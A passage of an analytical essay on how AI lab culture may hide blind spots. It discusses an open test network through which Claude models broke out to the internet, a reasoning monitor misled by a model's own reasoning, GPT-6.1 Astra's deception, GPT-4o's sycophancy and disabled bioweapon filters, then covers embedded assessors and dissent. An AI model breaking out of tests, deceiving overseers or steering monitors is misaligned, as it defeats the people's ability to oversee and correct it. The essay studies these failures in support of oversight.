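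Routine checks of the records would probably have missed the break-ins. The review covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found break-ins in six, or about one in 23,500. An engineer who read 500 of those records at random would have had a 98 percent chance of seeing no break-in. Hundreds of uneventful runs were therefore no better evidence of safety than NASA's 24 safe flights. A direct test of the connection would have worked regardless of which records anyone read.

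Whether anyone had doubted the network earlier matters most for the hypothesis. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked whether anybody at the company or its testing partner saw unusual activity before July 23, such as unexpected traffic leaving the test environments. It also asked who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs. The office noted that Anthropic's reply to an earlier letter hadn't addressed the question.

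The answer would help separate the possible causes. If nobody looked at the logs, the problem was a lack of monitoring, and socialization needn't have played a part. If an engineer saw the traffic and took it for a logging fault, a shared belief had affected how the engineer interpreted it. If an engineer reported the traffic but nobody followed up, the team had failed to listen.

### Mistakes in the investigation itself

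Anthropic's review contained two wrong assumptions of its own. The company used AI agents to search the records because there were so many and it wanted to disclose quickly, but the agents missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the gap in August while assembling records for METR, and then found the fourth incident. It then searched roughly 481 million records. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to examine, and the search found nothing else as serious.

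Anthropic also misjudged why the break-ins had happened. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which it said appeared to believe that the real systems were part of a simulation. Its own staff corrected that explanation about six weeks later, in September. After closer analysis, the company concluded that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the internet was real and had been reckless in pursuing their task. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed.

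In one follow-up experiment, Anthropic gave separate copies of Claude Mythos 5, one of the models involved, individual results from its run without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely than the original to recognize signs of a real system. They had the same training and abilities as the original and differed only in not having worked through the earlier part of the task.

The comparison resembles the one between a new engineer and an established team, and the result fits the hypothesis. But the original model had a task to complete and a prompt stating that it had no internet access. We can't tell from the experiment how much of its error came from the false statement, its own earlier reasoning, or the goal of finishing the task. The experiment also covers a model during a single run, so it is weak evidence about what happens to people over months.

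A false belief could also mislead the safeguards meant to catch it. Anthropic tested whether a new kind of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have flagged the incidents. It would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Monitors designed to block dangerous actions as they happen did catch this behavior reliably.

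The open network exposed another blind spot: Anthropic's pre-release checks hadn't shown that its models could behave so badly. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its limits. If the network had been sealed, as everyone believed, Anthropic might have learned this later, though not necessarily much later. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online during the institute's own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access for those tests.

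Anthropic has since added tests of this kind, improved its monitoring and set requirements for partners that test unreleased models without the usual safeguards. It expects that other gaps remain.

### Filters that didn't run

An error involving biological weapons lasted even longer. In May 2025, Anthropic first released models with filters meant to stop them from helping anyone build such weapons. The Next Web reports that until April 2026 the filters didn't run on any of the traffic through the platforms where contractors give feedback on the models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal testing had switched off both the blocking and the records that would have revealed the problem.

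A filter that is off raises no alarms, so neither a period without incidents nor a more careful reading of the records could have exposed the failure. Anyone who trusted the filters would have taken the lack of alarms as a sign that the contractors were behaving well. It is unclear who first realized that the filters weren't running. Even a team full of skeptical newcomers could have missed the error if none of them thought of the feedback platforms, which Anthropic's first risk report had also left out.

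Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed other failures too. The commentator Mowshowitz lists several, including agents that ran unmonitored with access to sensitive resources, and a production model that was trained directly on misaligned behavior. In another, grading during training put pressure on models' written reasoning, which could teach a model to make its reasoning look acceptable instead of honest. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for disclosing so much, and says he would have expected mistakes at least as bad. But he isn't persuaded by its argument that its monitoring would reveal seriously misbehaving models, because the company didn't notice its models reaching the internet until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look.

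### Errors that outside reviewers found

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. In May, METR objected that the report had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as negative and, more importantly, had overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially long before automating it completely. METR still agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

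Anthropic's public risk report in August acknowledged that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, but put the speedup below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR was allowed to read, was less definite. It gave a best estimate of slightly under two, which Anthropic suspected was too high if anything, but it also called a speedup of more than two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

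The difference mattered because Anthropic has a threshold meant to give early warning of dangerous acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, responded that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

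Anthropic's staff had written the doubt down, so this wasn't a blind spot inside the lab, but the doubt was missing from what they told the public. Socialization is a poor explanation for that, since it would have removed the doubt from the private version too.

The episode also shows that people outside a lab can share a wrong expectation. Mowshowitz was surprised that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and adds that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Neither Greenblatt nor METR's team had gone through Anthropic's onboarding. METR had asked the right question in May, but its staff changed their answer only after seeing the company's internal data.

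### Who noticed

The AI cases can be sorted by who first noticed that something was wrong:

| Who noticed | What they noticed |
|---|---|
| Newcomer | No known case |
| Long-serving employee | No confirmed case |
| Employee, length of service unknown | GPT-4o's odd behavior before its release; the records that Anthropic's first search missed; Anthropic's wrong explanation of the break-ins |
| Automated test or search | Anthropic's open test network, after OpenAI's disclosure; GPT-6.1 Astra's deception, with researchers |
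| Outside reviewer | The miscounted survey and the gap in the February argument; the understated speedup; Mythos 5's unauthorized actions in UK tests |
| User | GPT-4o's sycophancy after its release, with OpenAI's staff |
| Unclear | The filters that didn't run |

Newcomers may have taken part in these discoveries even though their row is empty. OpenAI calls its testers experienced but doesn't say how long they had worked there, and even less is known about the other employees. Finding out that a newcomer had taken part wouldn't mean much either. At least two-thirds of Anthropic's staff have been there for less than a year, so if five people picked at random had carried out the July review, the chance that at least one was a newcomer would be over 99 percent.

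Newcomers' successes are also less likely to become public. If a new engineer asks who last checked the network and somebody then closes the connection, no model breaks into anything and the lab has no incident to report. The errors that become public are mostly those nobody caught in time. They can show that a lab's newcomers failed to prevent some errors, but not how many others the newcomers prevented.

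A table like this depends heavily on what each lab chooses to publish. Most of the cases come from Anthropic, which publishes long and fairly candid risk reports. If two labs each held 20 false assumptions, and one found and disclosed ten while the other found and disclosed two, the lab that was better at finding them would appear to have five times as many problems.

### Errors that nobody has found

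Undetected blind spots are missing from every list, but there are ways to estimate how many exist. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. A lab could do much the same with two groups of reviewers who search separately for false assumptions. If they find a and b errors, and c of these are the same, the estimated total is

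a × b / c

For example, if one group finds 12 errors and the other finds 10, with 4 in common, the estimated total is 30. Together they have found 18, so about 12 remain.

This works only if the groups search independently, and shared beliefs break that condition. Reviewers who have learned to check the same things will tend to find the same errors. If eight of their discoveries overlap instead of four, the estimate falls to 15. They have then found 14 different errors and would conclude that only one is left, even if the true total is still 30. A team with common blind spots would miss more errors while having stronger apparent evidence that it had missed almost none.

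### Other explanations for the same failures

Lack of time is the explanation with the most direct support, because Anthropic cites it twice. Anthropic relied on an agentic search partly because it wanted to disclose the break-ins quickly, and it gives the same reason for its hasty explanation of them. Limited staff time could also explain why nobody had checked the network itself, though Anthropic doesn't say so.

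Some errors probably arose from how organizations divided the work. Anthropic and its testing partner misunderstood each other about internet access, and each could have assumed that the other had handled it. That mistake can happen even if neither group has shaped anyone's beliefs. OpenAI left a similar gap by testing changes to GPT-4o separately.

The role of competition is harder to assess. A company that needs to keep its users has a reason to trust a trial in which they liked the product, and this may have influenced OpenAI in April 2025. But OpenAI doesn't mention competitors in its explanation, and it was under at least as much pressure when it canceled GPT-6.1 Astra.

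Secrecy can delay the discovery of errors that several labs share. Anthropic found its open network because OpenAI had disclosed a failure. If OpenAI hadn't, the network could have stayed open months longer. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to correct a lab. McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic's redactions made METR's assessment harder to check, but he argued that the redacted details could help other labs go faster.

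These explanations are compatible with socialization, because a team that is short of time will naturally leave unchecked whatever everyone considers settled. Researchers could separate the two by asking staff, before anything goes wrong, which assumptions they would check if they had another month. Lack of time would be the better explanation if the network had been on that list, but if nobody had thought to include it, more time alone might not have helped.

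### Whether anyone has tested the hypothesis directly

No published study appears to measure how quickly an AI lab socializes its staff and compare this with how well the lab detects its errors. The evidence consists of simulations, research on other organizations, experiments with AI agents, and individual cases and recollections from the labs.

Collecting more cases would help only if labs also reported who found each error. If newcomers made up two-thirds of a safety team but found only half of its errors, a researcher would need about 50 errors with known discoverers to have an 80 percent chance of telling this shortfall apart from bad luck. Only around ten public cases are described here, and none includes the discoverer's length of service.

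An experiment inside a lab would be more informative. The lab could plant a harmless false statement in a team's documents, such as a claim that a dummy network has no outside connection, so that it would know the error in advance. It would give half of its recruits the team's conclusions in their first week. The other half would spend their first month examining the tests before reading those conclusions. If fast socialization hides errors, fewer recruits in the first group should notice the false statement.

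If 15 percent of one group and 30 percent of the other found the planted error, the experiment would need about 120 recruits in each group to detect the difference reliably. That is probably too many for a safety team, but not for a company that hires thousands of people a year. Planting several unrelated errors would reduce the number needed. Afterwards, the lab would have to tell everyone about the errors so that the team didn't come to believe them.

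## Outside reviewers, separate teams and protected dissent

A lab can change how it reviews its own work without waiting for the result of such an experiment. It could set up a second team that forms its own beliefs or bring in reviewers who learned theirs elsewhere, and either can preserve disagreement that socialization would otherwise remove. It could also make it safer for staff to voice doubts. That can help an engineer who still doubts the test network but has stopped saying so, though not one who no longer doubts it.

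### A second team that starts from scratch

Fang, Lee and Schilling (2010), in *Balancing Exploration and Exploitation Through Structural Design*, simulated an organization that has no code and is divided into partly isolated groups. Members learn from contacts who perform better than they do, and most of these contacts belong to their own small group. Fang and colleagues varied the number of links between groups.

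The organization learned most with a moderate number of links between groups. With no links, the groups kept their different beliefs, but a good idea in one group couldn't reach the others. With a great many links, ideas spread so fast that the groups soon had nothing left to learn from each other.

This suggests that safety teams should work separately before comparing notes. A second team would get the model, the test environment and the raw records. It would write down its own conclusions before seeing the first team's risk report or standard prompt, which might describe the network as sealed.

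Jo's simplified model gives a rough idea of the gain from separate teams. Suppose two people doubt the network, everyone else is wrong, p is 0.9 and q is 0.5. If both doubters are on the same team, that team has a 55 percent chance of correcting its error. If they are on separate teams, there is a 28 percent chance that both teams correct it and a 50 percent chance that only one does. When only one does, a lab that compares the teams' conclusions would find a disagreement it could investigate. In the remaining 22 percent of cases, both teams stay wrong and their agreement could be mistaken for confirmation.

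In both March's model and the simulation by Fang and colleagues, the organization can tell who knows better, but a lab can't do that for a blind spot. So when two safety teams disagree, the lab has to settle the question by testing, because deferring to the more respected team would defeat the purpose of having two.

At least two separate teams also have to examine the same question. OpenAI may have ended up with more groups when it divided the Preparedness team's work among existing teams, but no two of them necessarily examine the same assumption. Groups with too little contact can also each believe that the other has checked something, as Anthropic and its testing partner may have done. Similarly, Jansen, Tempelaar and colleagues (2009) argue that companies that separate new work from established work still need somebody to coordinate and integrate the results.

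Blind reviews could take little staff time. If five people spent two weeks on one before each quarterly release, the total would be 40 working weeks a year, less than one full-time job. It may be harder to find five suitable people who haven't already absorbed the first team's conclusions. If they all come from the same few training programs as the first team, separating the two teams won't make their beliefs independent.

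### What the embedded assessors can see and publish

People from outside the lab are the obvious alternative. Until recently, labs often gave outside testers only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deceptive behavior, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, well before such testers would have seen them. Many risks also depend on the procedures around a model, and a tester who receives only the model can't discover, for example, that the lab's test network is open.

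An embedded assessor is employed by an outside body but works inside the lab, with access close to an employee's. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving such access to a team from METR. Dmytro Sizov reports for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) that the team's six members get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. Anthropic encourages employees to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

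METR publishes its own assessments, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions within narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may comment on the redactions and say whether it considers them justified.

However, the assessment that METR published in November was done under broader terms, which let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR was free to disclose that the redactions covered most of its key evidence. The terms may have differed because the work had started before the October announcement.

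OpenAI named four embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on November 16. Their tasks and restrictions differ:

| Assessor at OpenAI | Subject | Notable condition |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would detect it | Can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently |
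| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then its monitoring | Sets its own priorities, but within that one run for now |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |

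Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has agreed to spend six weeks there, starting in early December. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists Transluce's conditions in unusual detail. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides on their requests for more access, and can request redactions. But Transluce takes no payment, will publish what it asked for and didn't get, and will give its unredacted findings to an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

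Transluce adds that its access isn't comparable to an employee's, though Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the four organizations good choices but concludes that the arrangement doesn't fulfill that promise. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

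### Questions outside the agreed scope

Redactions limit what the public can learn, but an assessor can still tell the lab about an error that the lab redacts from the published report. Finding blind spots depends less on redactions than on whether assessors can examine areas nobody thought to assign them. Anthropic's first risk report omitted the contractor platforms, and an assessor whose agreement covered only the risks in that report would have omitted them too.

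OpenAI's terms are fairly weak in this respect. Apollo will examine four claims and Transluce will review alignment tests, but neither task obviously covers the wiring of a test network. METR has more freedom because its task includes failures that OpenAI's existing tests and monitors may have missed, but at first it will cover only one training run. The six METR staff at Anthropic have a broader remit that includes the company's risks, incidents and practices.

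Assessors can also discover omissions by talking to staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help assessors find their blind spots. She objected that only two of the four organizations at OpenAI seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

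These rules probably exclude newcomers most, because a company will naturally approve the people who know most about the subject. If three employees doubt the test network and OpenAI has approved one in ten of its staff without regard to those doubts, there is a 27 percent chance that at least one of the three is approved. OpenAI says assessors may ask to speak to others, but they would have to know whom to ask for.

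The rule on attestation has a similar effect, because an engineer's suspicion about a network is the kind of statement that no document supports. A company has good reason to keep gossip out of a published report, and Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to attest to something. Apollo could still publish the point if it had the access to test the network itself.

### Whether the lab socializes its assessors

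Anthropic writes that it wants to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what the company understands. Evaluators need that knowledge, but employees who explain how a test works will usually also explain why they trust it. Closing the gap could therefore also remove doubts that evaluators still have and the company has lost.

METR's staff had time to absorb some of Anthropic's culture. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team, equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff, arrived at Anthropic on August 12, held about 15 interviews and stayed until October 29. Those 78 days cover most of the 30 to 90 days that Ellis and Bauer consider especially important for a newcomer. METR still published findings that contradicted the company's public risk report, so its staff hadn't simply adopted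 Anthropic's position by the end, though a longer stay will be a harder test of their independence.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to examine what had gone wrong with its supervision. His *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) described examiners who deferred too much to the banks they oversaw. One person told him that the deference had set in within three weeks on the job, which is half the time Transluce will spend at OpenAI.

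Beim also found that New York Fed staff were reluctant to speak up, and that some preferred to learn their boss's opinion before giving their own. An examiner could keep an independent view of a bank and still say nothing about it. The report relies on interviews done after a disaster, when people were looking for an explanation, and it doesn't compare examiners who stayed a long time with ones who moved on.

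Better evidence comes from *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014), a study of American banks that federal and state examiners visited alternately on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners downgraded banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did. Because the schedule didn't depend on a bank's condition, the difference must have come largely from the examiners. Agarwal and colleagues found little sign that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks, and concern for the local economy explained more of the leniency.

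Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) also cast doubt on the idea that examiners trade leniency for jobs. In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, they found that more regulators left for private banks when enforcement was strict, which would be odd if banks mainly rewarded leniency. Both studies are about incentives, though, and an examiner who wants nothing from a bank can still come to see its risks the way its managers do.

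Alternating examiners could work at a lab too. If METR and another organization assessed the same tests in alternate years, a consistent difference between their findings would show that at least one was missing something, though not which.

Gyges (2026) doubts that the comparison with banks holds. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, he points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator. He also considers METR too small and too close to the people it assesses. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees and that it works out of a research center that also hosts lab staff. Gyges thinks the standards for accountants would disqualify METR.

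METR has some protection against financial pressure. According to METR, it accepts no funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of frontier labs, although it uses a significant amount of free computing from the companies. But money wouldn't explain a shared blind spot. METR's technical staff now include Josh Engels, who left Google this year. People like him know where to look inside a lab, but they were also socialized at one before the assessment began, and learned which questions people there considered unnecessary.

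Replacing assessors regularly would bring in fresh doubts but lose some experience. If assessors lose a fifth of their remaining disagreements with the lab each month, those who stay for two years will hold an average of 21 percent of their original disagreements during their stay, compared with 61 percent for those who stay six months. Even if nobody contributes anything in the first two months, a six-month rotation would still make use of more than twice as much disagreement, on average, as a two-year one. But shorter stays would also expose a lab's secrets to more people, and some problems may take longer than six months to understand.

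OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods, and American law requires many senior bank examiners to wait a year after leaving the regulator before working for a bank they examined. Rules like these can reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but they can't stop an assessor from coming to trust the people they work with.

### Checking the checkers

If an assessor has absorbed a lab's mistake, someone else who sees the same evidence could correct it, but redactions make this difficult. Liam Byrne, who chairs the British parliamentary committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full version of METR's November report. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026) but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same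 day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11.

Giving the committee a confidential copy would allow a second opinion while keeping the details from rivals, which is Anthropic's reason for the redactions. But the committee would need members who can judge the evidence, and many people with that expertise have worked at a lab or know METR's staff.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, sees a deeper problem in the lack of settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, she argues that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on assessors' opaque judgment. An assessor who writes that a model is unlikely to be hiding its goals has no established rules to check against, as an auditor of company accounts does, and is offering a belief formed partly in conversation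 with people who already held it.

Repeatable tests help here because their results depend less on who runs them. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, stressed both repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). For example, any competent outsider could repeat a check for an open network, no matter how well the first assessor got on with the team.

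### Why people keep quiet

People inside the lab already have some of the doubts an outside reviewer might raise, but haven't voiced them. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed employees in several industries and found that most had at some point kept a concern from their superiors. They commonly feared being seen as troublemakers or damaging a relationship. Many also thought speaking up would make no difference.

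A lab can reduce fear by promising not to punish people who speak up and keeping the promise, but only a record of acting on reports will convince people that reporting is worth the trouble. In terms of March's model, silence from either fear or futility lowers q but leaves people's doubts intact, so a lab can recover them more easily than doubts that socialization has erased.

Some organizations try to overcome silence by asking someone to argue against the group. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared groups that included a real dissenter with groups in which someone played devil's advocate. Real dissent stimulated original thinking better than any of the three forms of devil's advocacy tested. In related work, Nemeth and other colleagues found that an appointed advocate could lead people to think of more support for the view they already held.

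The participants were strangers in a short experiment who discussed a problem they couldn't test. How much the result matters for a safety team depends on whether the team can test the question it faces. An engineer assigned to attack the team's network will find the open route whether or not they believed beforehand that it existed. But whether a model would hide its goals is still largely a matter of argument, and on that question a lab can't easily replace a colleague who has thought about it for a year and remains unconvinced.

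Real dissenters take up more time than appointed ones because they keep objecting after the meeting ends. Most of them will also be wrong about most things. But if a lab protects only the dissenters who turn out to be right, everyone else will learn to stay quiet until they are sure, and people are usually sure about a blind spot only after it has caused an accident.

### What the law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees who report dangers if those employees are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It should therefore protect much of a safety team. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company authorized to investigate. They must have reasonable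 cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act.

The engineer with a hunch about the network would have trouble meeting that standard. Until someone checks, the engineer can't point to a specific danger, and nobody has broken a rule by sincerely believing that the network is sealed. The same problem arises in the European Union, where whistleblower protection covers people who report breaches of the AI Act. Laws like these work best when somebody knows about a danger and others are suppressing the knowledge, whereas hardly anyone knows about the danger in a blind spot.

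Another part of the California act may be more useful. It requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports and to give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation. A lab could accept ordinary doubts through the same channel. Anonymity would address the fear of speaking up, and the updates would also address the sense that doing so is futile, because a manager would have to write down what somebody had done about the question.

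Anonymity makes it harder for colleagues to ask an engineer what made the network look suspicious, and on a team of ten they will probably guess who wrote the report. It also prevents them from considering the engineer's reputation, which hurts a respected employee and helps an unknown one.

### Staff who disagree in public

In September and October 2026, employees of several labs publicly disagreed with their companies under their own names. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, two of its research leaders backed parts of his warning, as Nolan reported. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent and wrote that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads its Cognitive Oversight team, wrote that researchers still had no reliable way to align such systems. In July,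 more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs had signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development.

Some of this dissent seems to have changed what companies do. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticized. Employees say they also helped move the company from resisting regulation toward working with state lawmakers. OpenAI attributes its positions mainly to what it sees in its own technology, and people close to the companies told Curi that executives were also responding to a political backlash.

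Two team leaders were free to say publicly that their employer has no plan for its central problem, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that lab culture silences everyone.

It is weaker evidence about a newcomer's doubts. Curi explains that the best researchers have enormous leverage over their employers because they are so scarce. A junior engineer in their second month has almost none, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers that autumn, whatever the reason, won't have made junior staff more willing to speak up.

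The content of the dissent matters too. Hubinger wrote that "we" believe AI could kill everyone, and Marks wrote that the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are. If that's right, Anthropic teaches its staff to worry about extinction, or at least selects and promotes people who do. Employees who voice that worry disagree with the company's conduct but agree with much of its code. It takes a different kind of independence to tell colleagues who share the worry that the test they rely on doesn't work.

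Marks did mention that models from several developers had hacked their way out of secure test environments, but the labs had already disclosed this. Nobody is known to have warned publicly about the networks beforehand, but a responsible engineer would have raised the problem internally, where outsiders couldn't see it.

### Asking newcomers before training them

The easiest remedy is to write down what recruits find strange before anyone explains it to them. No organization appears to have published results from doing this systematically, so there is no public evidence of how many errors it would reveal.

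*Breaking Them In or Eliciting Their Best?* (Cable, Gino and Staats, 2013) reports perhaps the closest experiment, which varied the first sessions that new staff attended at Wipro, an Indian outsourcing company. Some sessions focused on pride in the company. In others, recruits reflected on their own strengths and how they might use them at work. The recruits who reflected on their strengths were more likely to stay, and their customers were more satisfied. Onboarding can evidently succeed without starting from the organization's identity. But the recruits' job was to answer customers' questions, and the experiment didn't measure whether they noticed the company's mistakes.

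Before asking recruits for their doubts, a lab could estimate how much staff time the follow-up would take. If 50 recruits a year each listed three doubts and half of these were duplicates, staff would have 75 to look into. At two hours each, this would take 150 hours, or about four weeks of one person's time. If one doubt in 50 revealed a real error, the lab would find one or two errors a year, spending around 100 hours for each. Many doubts about models would take far longer than two hours to investigate, so the lab would probably start with questions it can check quickly, such as who last tested the network and when.

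Someone also has to tell the recruits what came of their doubts. A recruit who learns that a colleague tested the network last week has good reason to stop worrying, but one who never gets an answer may conclude that the team isn't interested and keep the next doubt private.
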